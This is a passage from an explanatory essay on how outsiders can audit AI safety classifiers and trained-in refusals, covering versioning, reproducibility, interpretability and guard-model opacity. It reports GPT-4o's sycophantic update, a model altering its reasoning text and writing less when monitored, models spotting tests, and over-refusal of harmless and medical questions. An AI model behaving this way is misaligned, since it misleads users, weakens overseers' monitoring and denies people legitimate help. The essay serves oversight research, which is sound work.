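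The changes also distorted a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, scored each language model's output when the model was added and then kept the score, so it was comparing results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and the ranking changed in 24 places. Many models had similar shares, so one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The scores of recently added models stayed the same, as expected if the classifier had changed before they were added.

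A change in the classifier lowered the worst-case toxicity score of one published method for making models less toxic from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and the researchers found no announcement that explained it. Anyone who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with the published 33.2% would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from the classifier.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 and won't help users migrate, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to re-run any version. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can look up those scores but can't use the archive to score new text.

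### Noticing a change from outside

Pozzobon and colleagues suggest a precaution that doesn't need the company's help. A benchmark's maintainers keep a control set of fixed texts and rescore it every time they add a model. If the control scores change, they rescore everything. This check shows that something has changed, at least for texts like those in the control set, but not what or why.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks both kinds of enforcement over time. At regular intervals, its system sends Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation classifier and asks several main models to repeat the passages. In the summer of 2025, the classifier's results stayed constant between public updates. GPT-4.1, one of the main models, began refusing substantially more content about Israel in August without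 announcement. The classifier was the steadier of the two in this comparison, so a separate classifier is not especially prone to silent change.

### What a re-run needs

A decision record lists the classifier version, the policy version and the threshold. The decision can be re-run only if someone has kept all three, along with a few other things the record usually leaves out.

| What to keep | What can happen without it |
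|---|---|
| The full input | There is nothing to run; a hash won't do |
| Weights | A retrained classifier gives the same text another score |
| Written policy or prompt | A classifier that reads its policy at each use applies a different rule |
| Threshold | The same score leads to the opposite verdict |
| Preprocessing | The classifier receives different text from the original |
| Software and hardware settings | The arithmetic comes out slightly differently |

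Preprocessing is probably the easiest to forget. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Someone who ran a long comment through the same weights without truncating it could get a different score and wrongly conclude that the classifier had changed.

Re-running a decision by Fable 5's cybersecurity check requires more than the table lists. If the programmer with the C library complained about a flag from 10 June, Anthropic would need the launch classifier, which was replaced at the end of that month. It would also need the rule for combining the probe's score with the larger classifier's, and Fable 5 itself, because the probe reads the model's internal activity. Once a company deletes a main model, it can no longer re-run verdicts that depended on a probe, even if it has kept every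 classifier.

### Why the same classifier can give two scores

A re-run may not reproduce the original score exactly, even with everything in the table except identical settings. Some of the variation is deliberate, because a model that writes text normally picks each token partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely token, and fixing the "seed" makes it repeat the same random choices. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that experiments have shown outputs can still differ with both settings in place, although people commonly assume the two are enough.

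The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a request may be placed in a different batch each time. A classifier's score can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server was.

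Engineers now know how to prevent this. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published routines whose results don't depend on the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. SGLang and vLLM, two programs for serving language models, have adopted the approach. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could slow its whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. It proposes generating the answer the fast way, verifying it and redoing any part that fails the check, so that the extra work is mainly limited to the requests that need repeatable output.

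Repeatability on one system doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with pairs of implementations that are each deterministic but give different outputs. The software and hardware settings therefore belong on the list.

For most verdicts, rounding probably doesn't matter. If it can move a score $s$ by at most $\epsilon$, the verdict can only flip when the score is that close to the threshold $t$:

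$$|s - t| \le \epsilon$$

With a threshold of 0.7 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, an input with a logged score of 0.82 will get the same verdict when re-run, while one with a score of 0.7004 might not. An inspector can tell from the log which verdicts might change.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning are less predictable. Rounding can change one word, and everything after it may then differ. Reasoning tends to push scores to the extremes, as in the Apple study, so a re-run that followed a different line of reasoning could produce a score far from the original. A developer who chooses such a classifier because it gives reasons would need to save the reasoning text or make the computation repeatable.

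The company also has to accept the slower, repeatable method before it knows which decisions someone will dispute, because a later run with that method may not exactly match an original run that used the fast one. The company could score every flagged exchange a second time with the repeatable method and log that score as well. At a flag rate of 0.05%, this would add very little computation, but it would leave out the exchanges that the classifier passed, which matter most to an inspector looking for missed harm.

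### From classifiers to a language model at X

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines in 2023, and a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code and describe a move away from supervised classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples. In the 2023 design, these classifiers made the safety decisions, and outsiders could see how X had built them, though not their weights. In the 2025 design, some of those decisions depend on X's language model, Grok. Filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The published code includes the filters but not Grok's prompts, its weights or what counts as spam.

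Grok labels each post once, and the system stores the label for later use. An auditor who ran Grok on the same post again might get a different label. Bekavac and Mayer therefore argue that publishing the prompts and weights would make the system easier to inspect but "would not restore reproducibility". They say the old classifiers always gave the same output for the same input.

This contrast seems too sharp. A supervised classifier can also be a neural network whose scores vary with rounding, and a language model can give repeatable output if its operator fixes the settings and uses the right routines. With the prompts, weights and settings, an auditor could probably replay most of Grok's labels. But Bekavac and Mayer are right that prompts and weights alone aren't enough, and that outputs should be stored as well. If X kept each label with its date and the version of Grok that produced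 it, an auditor would know what a filter had acted on even if no re-run reproduced the label.

The audit covers published code, which may differ from what X runs. The Grok filters are off by default in that code, and X has not published the settings it uses in production. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied has had only two substantive updates since its first release. X published a rewritten version separately in January 2026, which they did not analyse. Anyone who re-runs the public code to check a past decision may therefore be running a different version from the one that made it. Bekavac and Mayer want X to version its releases in step with production.

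### Exact replay and hash trails

Some systems keep a hash trail, which takes far fewer resources than preserving everything needed for a replay. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built one into a tool that uses language models to draft safety analyses of machines and software. For each run, the tool saves the model's name, temperature and seed, the version of its own code, and a hash of the constitution it worked from. For each call to the model, it logs hashes of the prompt and response but by default doesn't store the text.

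If someone later produces a prompt and a response, anyone with the log can check them against the logged hashes. A match proves what the tool sent and what came back, but not that the model would give the same response again or that the response was right. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may replace a model behind an unchanged name. A re-run would then probably produce a different hash, but so would a rounding difference that changed one word, and an inspector couldn't tell from the hashes alone which had happened. A classifier's log should therefore include the numerical score, so that the inspector can see whether a re-run is off by 0.0002 or by 0.4.

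A company that holds its own hash trail could also rewrite it, so outsiders would have to trust the company. It could address this by depositing the hashes with an outside body as it makes the decisions. It could also deposit a hash of the classifier's weights, but this would not show that those weights had handled real traffic. Bekavac and Mayer raise the same problem with published code, since outsiders can't confirm that it is the code a company runs.

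Replay can help an auditor check which weights produced past decisions. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 decisions from a log that the company deposited months earlier, runs the deposited weights on the original inputs, and gets the logged score each time. That result would be hard to explain unless those weights, or very similar ones, had produced the scores.

### What moderation services offer today

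Several companies offer free or paid access to moderation classifiers, and they differ in how much a customer can pin to a fixed version. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a "latest" model and a snapshot dated September 2024, which customers can request by name. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise OpenAI for offering only a "latest" model that may change without notice. However, the examples in OpenAI's moderation guide use "latest", so a developer who copies them gets the version that can change. OpenAI warns in the guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that customers may have to recalibrate rules based on its scores.

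Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company shut down its previous moderation models, including one with a fixed version number, in October 2025 after six months' notice. Six months is a reasonable time to move software to a new model, but a complaint or a court case can easily take longer.

The French company Mistral puts a date in the name of its moderation model, and its *Moderation & Guardrailing* page lists 2603 as the current version. Mistral has deprecated the previous version, 2411, and changed the policy categories in its replacement, so re-running an old decision on the new model would test it against different rules. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API* lets the caller choose between two numbered versions of its text moderation model.

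In *Deploy your guardrail*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a version is a snapshot of the customer's own configuration, which doesn't necessarily keep the underlying model the same. Customers can also choose between an older and a newer tier of safeguards. *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that some customers may want to stay on the older tier if they haven't yet retested their thresholds on the newer one.

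Users of Microsoft's Azure may be unable to tell whether its content filter has changed. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, described a prompt that had triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time in July. Some weeks later, the same prompt consistently passed the filter, with the same model and filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that the filter had no public changelog. This is one user's experience, and an update may not have been the cause, but Donoher had no way to find out.

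A classifier with openly available weights gives the customer the most control. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard can keep running that version, whatever its developer does. Hartmann and colleagues recommend such models for new projects, but warn that people are no more careful about versioning the prompts that define the policy than companies were about versioning their models.

In all these cases, separation made pinned versions possible, but someone still had to decide to provide them. Storage cost is rarely a good reason not to keep old weights, since a classifier with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 16 gigabytes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety systems can become outdated as language and social norms change. That is a better reason to stop using old versions on live traffic, but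 a company can still keep them for inspectors.

Jigsaw could still do this for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to release the model versions for each language and the instructions it gave its human labellers, which they expect would cost very little. They also point to Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting down.

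## What can be checked about safety trained into the weights

Main models can have pinned versions too. OpenAI has long let developers request a model by a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. To re-run a refusal trained into one of these versions, an inspector needs the weights, the full conversation, the sampling settings and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the user's first message). Re-running Fable 5's cybersecurity check requires all of these and the classifiers.

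A main model's answers vary from run to run, so one re-run proves little. An inspector would have to send the same request many times and count the refusals to tell whether the model refuses it almost always or one time in three.

Outsiders also have to trust that a model name still refers to the same weights. *SpecEval* (2025), a study that tests models against their developers' published rules, cites audits showing that providers may serve quantized models without disclosing it. Quantizing rounds the weights to fewer digits to save computing power, and it might cause the model to answer a request that the original only just refused. People who use a consumer app usually can't choose to stay on a fixed version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*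 (2025).

### Published rules and tests of them

Anyone can read the main written policies for trained-in safety. Anthropic publishes the constitution that describes the values it trains Claude towards. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, honesty and personality (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* gives public understanding as a core reason for having the document.

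A model can depart from such a document just as a classifier can depart from its constitution, so it has to be tested. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tests models with an automated auditing agent that runs adversarial scenarios and with a separate search for failures in single exchanges. The researchers then check the flagged transcripts against the relevant document. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and the rate on the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

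These rates come from scenarios meant to provoke violations, so they don't estimate how often users encounter one. They also can't be used to rank the two companies, because each model family was tested against a different document. A company could lower its rate by writing vaguer rules, much as a looser policy reduces a classifier's false positives.

*SpecEval* proposes as a minimum standard that a model should satisfy its developer's own written rules when judged by the developer's own model. A failure is hard for the company to dismiss, since no outsider interpreted the rules. A pass is weaker evidence, because the model and the judge may share blind spots.

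Companies run tests of this kind themselves. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models include tests for violations of the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Tests before release can also detect a shift in a model's refusal boundary. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the models become less resistant to jailbreaks.

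A main model may recognise that it is being tested, which is probably not a problem with a small classifier that only outputs a score. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is measuring and found, to its surprise, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but the rates they measured could be too high or too low.

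Live traffic avoids some of this, but OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them. A company that enforces a rule through both classifiers and training has the least live evidence about its trained-in safety on the requests that its classifiers stop.

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, divides evidence that a model follows its spec into evidence about the model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's processes. Some evidence of both kinds exists, but there are significant gaps. Process evidence matters more for trained-in safety than for a classifier, because testing can cover very little of what a main model does.

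### Reasoning text and internal activity

Many main models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a trained-in refusal can come with a stated reason. These stated reasons became weaker evidence during 2026. OpenAI tested whether its models could alter their reasoning text when told to. On reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra also sometimes wrote far less when the testers said they were monitoring it.

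The 60.9% measures what Astra can do when instructed, not how often its reasoning misleads anyone. OpenAI also said that Astra can't yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The reasoning text for an ordinary refusal is probably still worth reading, but an inspector can't treat it as a record of what caused the refusal, and some of the cause may never appear in it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

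The remaining thing to check is the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model. One turns the activity, recorded as a list of numbers, into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the numbers accurately, so the description has to contain real information, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true or readable.

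Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had registered that it was in a test, but neither its answers nor its reasoning text showed this. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, which was sensible because the tool can produce plausible but wrong sentences.

Other researchers work with single neurons, the smallest computing units in a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The company Goodfire is more optimistic. By its own way of counting, it estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function. *I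 Can See Everything*, a commentary on that work, calls it important but in some ways overstated. Even if auditors knew what most neurons do, they would still be far from knowing how billions of weights combine to produce one refusal.

As of December 2026, two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from trying to explain models completely. Smith explained Google DeepMind's shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. An inspector with access to the weights can now look for particular things inside a model, such as signs that it has recognised a test, but nobody can yet extract the complete rule by which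 it refuses requests.

### Extracting a classifier from inside the model

Researchers can extract an approximation of that rule, though. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) started from the idea that safety training creates a classifier inside the main model to decide whether to refuse or comply. They tried to copy this classifier from five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights each.

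A model of this kind passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers cut the stack after a chosen layer and took the list $h$ for the last token of the prompt. They then trained a probe on it to predict whether the whole model would refuse:

$$C(h) = \sigma(A \cdot h + b)$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The training labels came from the model's own answers, which a separate program sorted into refusals and compliance, so the extract was supposed to copy the model's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. The researchers repeated this for cuts at different depths, using 1,040 prompts from the AdvBench dataset and 1,000 from OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals.

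The responses to the prompts also gave ordinary error rates for each main model. On OR-Bench, Llama 2 refused 499 of 500 harmful prompts but also 208 of 500 harmless ones. Gemma 1 refused 466 of the harmful prompts and 19 of the harmless ones. In classifier terms, Llama 2 had a recall of 99.8% and a false positive rate of 41.6%, and Gemma 1 had a recall of 93.2% and a false positive rate of 3.8%.

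Extracts with as little as 20% of the layers matched their models' refusals with an F1 above 0.8. Llama 2 refused 707 of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, so a program that always predicted a refusal would already have an F1 of 0.83 there. The result means more on AdvBench, where the models refused about half the prompts and the same program would have an F1 between 0.64 and 0.72.

The extracts also needed more of the model on harder tests. For Gemma 1, an extract trained and tested on AdvBench reached an F1 of 0.9 with about 20% of the layers. When the researchers tested it on OR-Bench instead, it needed about 50%. On inputs altered to get past the main model, extracts with less than half the layers didn't reliably reproduce the model's errors. Given both results, an extract probably needs about half the model rather than a fifth.

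Safety trained into the weights can be partly isolated. Someone with the weights can build a small classifier that predicts the model's refusals fairly well, then log its scores, set a threshold and test it on thousands of examples. But the model layers this classifier uses also process grammar, code and everything else in the prompt, so a developer who finds the refusal decision there still can't remove and replace it as a separate part.

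The extract can also become inaccurate if recognising harm and refusing it are separate steps, as some evidence suggests. Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, found that the open model Mistral-7B correctly judged whether prompts were safe 84% of the time on a difficult set, but gave unsafe answers to half the prompts it answered from the same collection. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data suppressed refusals in models that take sound as input but left their detection of harm intact. An extract that relied on the detection step might keep predicting refusals after the model had stopped making them.

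### One set of weights for every behaviour

Developers can't easily change one behaviour in the weights and leave the rest alone. The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

In the update, OpenAI tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

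An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone touching the older signal. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours the candid answer. A new signal from user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and counts for 0.6 as much:

$$0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.98 \qquad\qquad 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 1.02$$

Training now favours flattery. In OpenAI's case, each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

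The tests before launch did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's standard test sets generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good test results and user trial, a decision it later called wrong.

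OpenAI's published Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so outsiders had a standard to judge the update by, even though OpenAI hadn't turned that rule into a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Within a week, ChatGPT users had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with the changed system prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o. An inspector looking into an answer from that Monday would need to know which snapshot and which system prompt produced it.

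Versioning let OpenAI return quickly to the previous model, which it had kept. But it had to restore the whole model, presumably losing any improvements in the update. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Fable 5's classifiers without changing the main model.

Research on fine-tuning shows that updates can weaken refusals, which the sycophancy case doesn't show because sycophancy isn't a refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school-level maths problems substantially reduced the safety of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. The audio study cites a 2023 paper whose title already mentions this effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, and that this also explains why safety can be recovered afterwards.

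These experiments used small models, and the training data in *When Safety Routing Breaks* contained no examples of refusals. A large developer can include such examples and repeat its refusal tests before release, so its own updates probably do less damage. The risk is greater when customers adapt an open model. The developer's refusal test results no longer apply to the adapted model, and a customer who wanted a better maths tutor may not think to repeat the tests.

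A good test result after a change to the weights can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Safety modules that come off

Some researchers put the safety training into a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. Chrabąszcz and colleagues built such a module for Mistral-7B. If $W$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the changes learned in safety training, the model runs with

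$$W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

where $\alpha$ is any number from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Switching the module fully on cut unsafe answers from 50% to 3%, but also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave intermediate results on both. The researchers therefore proposed leaving the module off for ordinary prompts and switching it on only when a small classifier flags one.

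Krishna and colleagues, who argued that ordinary training entangles safety with everything else, leave the original weights untouched. Their module takes in the main model's internal activity and produces its own scores for the next word. The system mixes these, $z_{\text{module}}$, with the main model's scores, $z_{\text{main}}$, and turns the result into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{main}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{module}}\big]$$

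At $\lambda = 1$ the main model answers alone, and lower values give the module more influence. In one version, a second module classifies the prompt and sets $\lambda$. This version improved safety by 93% on a test of harmful requests while keeping 98% of the main model's performance on a conversation test.

Such a module offers an inspector many of the same conveniences as a classifier. It can have its own version number, and the system can log $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ for every answer. Someone can also rerun a disputed request with the module off to see whether the model would still have refused, which is hard to find out when the safety training was applied to the whole model.

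The module is still a learned model, and a log of $\lambda$ doesn't show why it favoured a refusal. Like a probe, it depends on a particular main model, so a new main model needs a new module and new tests. Both research groups used main models of about 7 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A detachable module also may not be visible. Anthropic listed training a small number of weights among the methods for the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

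### Judgement that uses context

One reason to leave decisions to the main model is that it can draw on more context. The programmer's request to find memory errors could come from a maintainer or an attacker. By the time the main model answers, it may have processed the whole C library, its build files and an earlier request to write a patch. A classifier small enough to screen all traffic can infer much less from that material, even when it receives all of it.

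Krishna and colleagues compared a small standalone classifier with a module of the same size that could use the main model's internal activity. At detecting made-up content, the standalone classifier had an AUC of 0.61 and the module 0.88. The gap was much smaller for unsafe messages, 0.90 against 0.93. A standalone classifier as large as the main model scored 0.89 on made-up content, so the small one probably did poorly because it was small, not because it was separate. A company could get much of the benefit of context from a large separate classifier if it were willing to pay to run a second large model on every exchange.

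An auditor can test whether a main model uses context well by giving it the same request in different contexts. The programmer's request could appear alone, inside a project with the programmer's own earlier changes, or after a message saying the code belongs to a company that hasn't given permission. The model should be most willing to help in the second case and least willing in the third.

An auditor can only sample the contexts in which a request might appear, because there are too many to test. With ten yes-or-no facts that might matter, one request has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible contexts. Running each 20 times to allow for random variation produces over 20,000 answers, and someone has to decide the right answer in each context, which published rules won't always specify. Sampling is most likely to miss the unusual combinations where good judgement matters most.

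Much of the context also comes from the user, and usually neither the model nor the auditor can check it. A model that helps anyone who claims to maintain the library isn't showing good judgement. The auditor can still measure how far the refusal rate falls when that claim is added to an otherwise identical request. A large fall for a dangerous request would be a serious finding, and the test needs only a few hundred answers.

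Individual complaints are harder to settle. If a classifier scores only the latest message, two people who send the same text to the same version should get practically the same score, and a clear difference points to a fault. A main model that uses context is supposed to take the rest of the conversation into account, so a different response to the same text doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. If the model refuses a programmer's request but helps a colleague with the same one, the programmer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or responded to something in the colleague's conversation.

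## Whether the classifier's learned boundary is as opaque as the model's

Whether a separate classifier is as opaque as the main model it monitors depends on what "opaque" means. The objection that it is equally opaque rests on three claims that mostly hold: many classifiers are fine-tuned language models with billions of weights, they learn their decision boundaries from examples without anyone writing the boundaries down, and nobody can read those boundaries off the weights.

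### Where the boundary comes from

The claim about size is right for most openly available guard models. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them, from developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. All 18 began as general language models, and 15 have at least a billion weights. The largest has 20 billion, more than many of the main models that safety researchers study.

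Some classifiers are much smaller. The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, called LEG, comes in versions with 22 million to 304 million weights. On one test set, the largest version had an F1 of 0.875, compared with 0.868 for a guard with 8 billion weights. Even the smallest version has too many weights for a person to read, so shrinking the classifier to this size doesn't make its boundary readable. A probe has few enough weights to print out, but they apply to the main model's internal activity, so nobody can interpret them without understanding the main model.

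A classifier learns the written policy only indirectly, through labelled examples. To build its guard *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba started with a list of 28 kinds of harm. One large language model labelled examples according to the list, a more capable one checked the labels, and the guard was trained on the resulting 2.8 million examples. Its boundary therefore approximates how two other models applied the list. Studying the examples instead of the weights would take one person about 7,800 hours at ten seconds per example.

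A guard's boundary may depend on its base model as well as its labelled examples. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally did better than guards of similar size built on other models. The guards also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. If the base model does matter, part of a guard's boundary comes from training done before anyone wrote the guard's policy.

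Examples can also teach the wrong lesson. LEG's developers discuss the word "kill", which appears mostly in harmful prompts. A classifier that learned to treat the word itself as dangerous would flag someone who asked how to kill a computer process, and nobody could foresee that by reading the policy. (They designed part of LEG's training to switch off in such cases.)

### Three meanings of "opaque"

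Calling a classifier opaque can mean that people can't predict its verdict on an input, can't explain a verdict it has given, or can't verify that it follows a rule on every input. A system can be opaque in one of these ways but not another. For example, most people can predict what a pocket calculator will show even if they can't explain its circuits.

The objection is right that nobody can read the rule off the weights of either a classifier or a main model, but their verdicts may still differ in how hard they are to predict, explain or verify.

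### Predicting a verdict

A classifier gives each request a single score, while the main model can answer it in an enormous number of ways. An auditor can learn a pinned classifier's verdict on a request from one run, unless the score is so close to the threshold that rounding could change the verdict. If the main model refuses a request about half the time, an auditor who runs it 20 times can estimate its refusal rate only with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

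Scores also help an inspector find the boundary. The inspector can sort a million logged exchanges by score and read a few hundred from just either side of the threshold. If most of those just above it are ordinary debugging questions, the inspector has learned where the boundary runs without reading any weights. A main model has no such score, although researchers have trained small parts taken from such models to predict the models' refusals fairly well.

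A classifier's narrow output doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible requests of 20 tokens. Testing can predict verdicts only on requests that resemble the ones tested.

Fable 5's early biology blocks show how far a classifier's boundary can be from what a reader of its policy would expect. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries at launch, and anyone who knew this could have predicted that "What is protein?" would trigger a fallback. Someone who had read only Fable 5's biology constitution would have expected an answer, if that constitution resembled the published example that permits high-school chemistry. The fallback therefore reflects a very wide safety margin and doesn't show that the classifier surprised its developers.

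Medical questions are a harder case, because the phrase "almost all biology" doesn't make clear whether a patient's symptoms count as biology. In the biomedical study, Fable 5 refused all but seven of 1,122 rare-disease cases but only about 15% of the other questions. If a classifier was responsible, as seems likely, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that difference from a written policy. After seeing the results of the first hundred rare-disease cases, though, an observer could have predicted with near certainty that the next one would be refused.

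Testing can predict a main model's refusals in the same way, but it takes more runs and more judgement. The results also carry over less well to new conversations, because a refusal may depend on what came earlier in the conversation. The classifier is therefore clearly less opaque than the main model, in the sense that its decisions are easier to predict.

### Classifiers that read the policy

One proposed remedy is a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives the written policy for each decision. OpenAI developed the approach in its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Editing a written policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

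Safety Reasoner needs a lot of computing power to compare content with a written policy. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that select content for Safety Reasoner to review. An ordinary learned boundary therefore still determines which content is compared with the written policy.

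*YuFeng-XGuard* can also apply rules that an operator supplies at run time. To train it for this, another model wrote new rules for existing examples. Some of these rules reversed the original verdict, so the guard had to follow the rule instead of what it had already learned about harm. For the built-in categories, however, the guard receives only the names and relies on meanings it learned during training, so its default policy is still a learned boundary.

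The developers built two tests of how well guards follow rules supplied at run time. One added rules for an online shop, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. The other widened or narrowed the guards' existing categories.

| Guard | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
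| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |

The ranking means little, because YuFeng-XGuard's developers built both tests and had trained their guard on similar tasks. In the test with new rules, nearly every flag was correct, but in the test that changed the rules for a familiar category, about a third of YuFeng-XGuard's flags and nearly half of gpt-oss-safeguard's were wrong. This may be because a guard keeps applying the definition it learned in training after the written definition changes.

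A guard can also misapply a rule that nobody has changed. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products, along with the reasoning and answer that followed. Their benchmark has a category for biased, inaccurate or reckless answers on subjects such as finance, and the guard treated a general overview as unqualified financial advice. The error resembles the one that worried Fable 5's medical users. But the guard's explanation showed which rule it had misapplied, whereas a Fable 5 user learned at most that the request had fallen under "bio".

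### Whether the reasons drive the verdict

An explanation is useful to an inspector mainly if it describes what produced the verdict. The order of the output gives a first clue. YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation afterwards, if anyone wants one. Training maximises

$$\log P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{input}) + \log P(\text{reason} \mid \text{verdict}, \text{input})$$

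When the guard is running, it gives its verdict before it writes the explanation, so the explanation depends on the verdict and can't have caused it.

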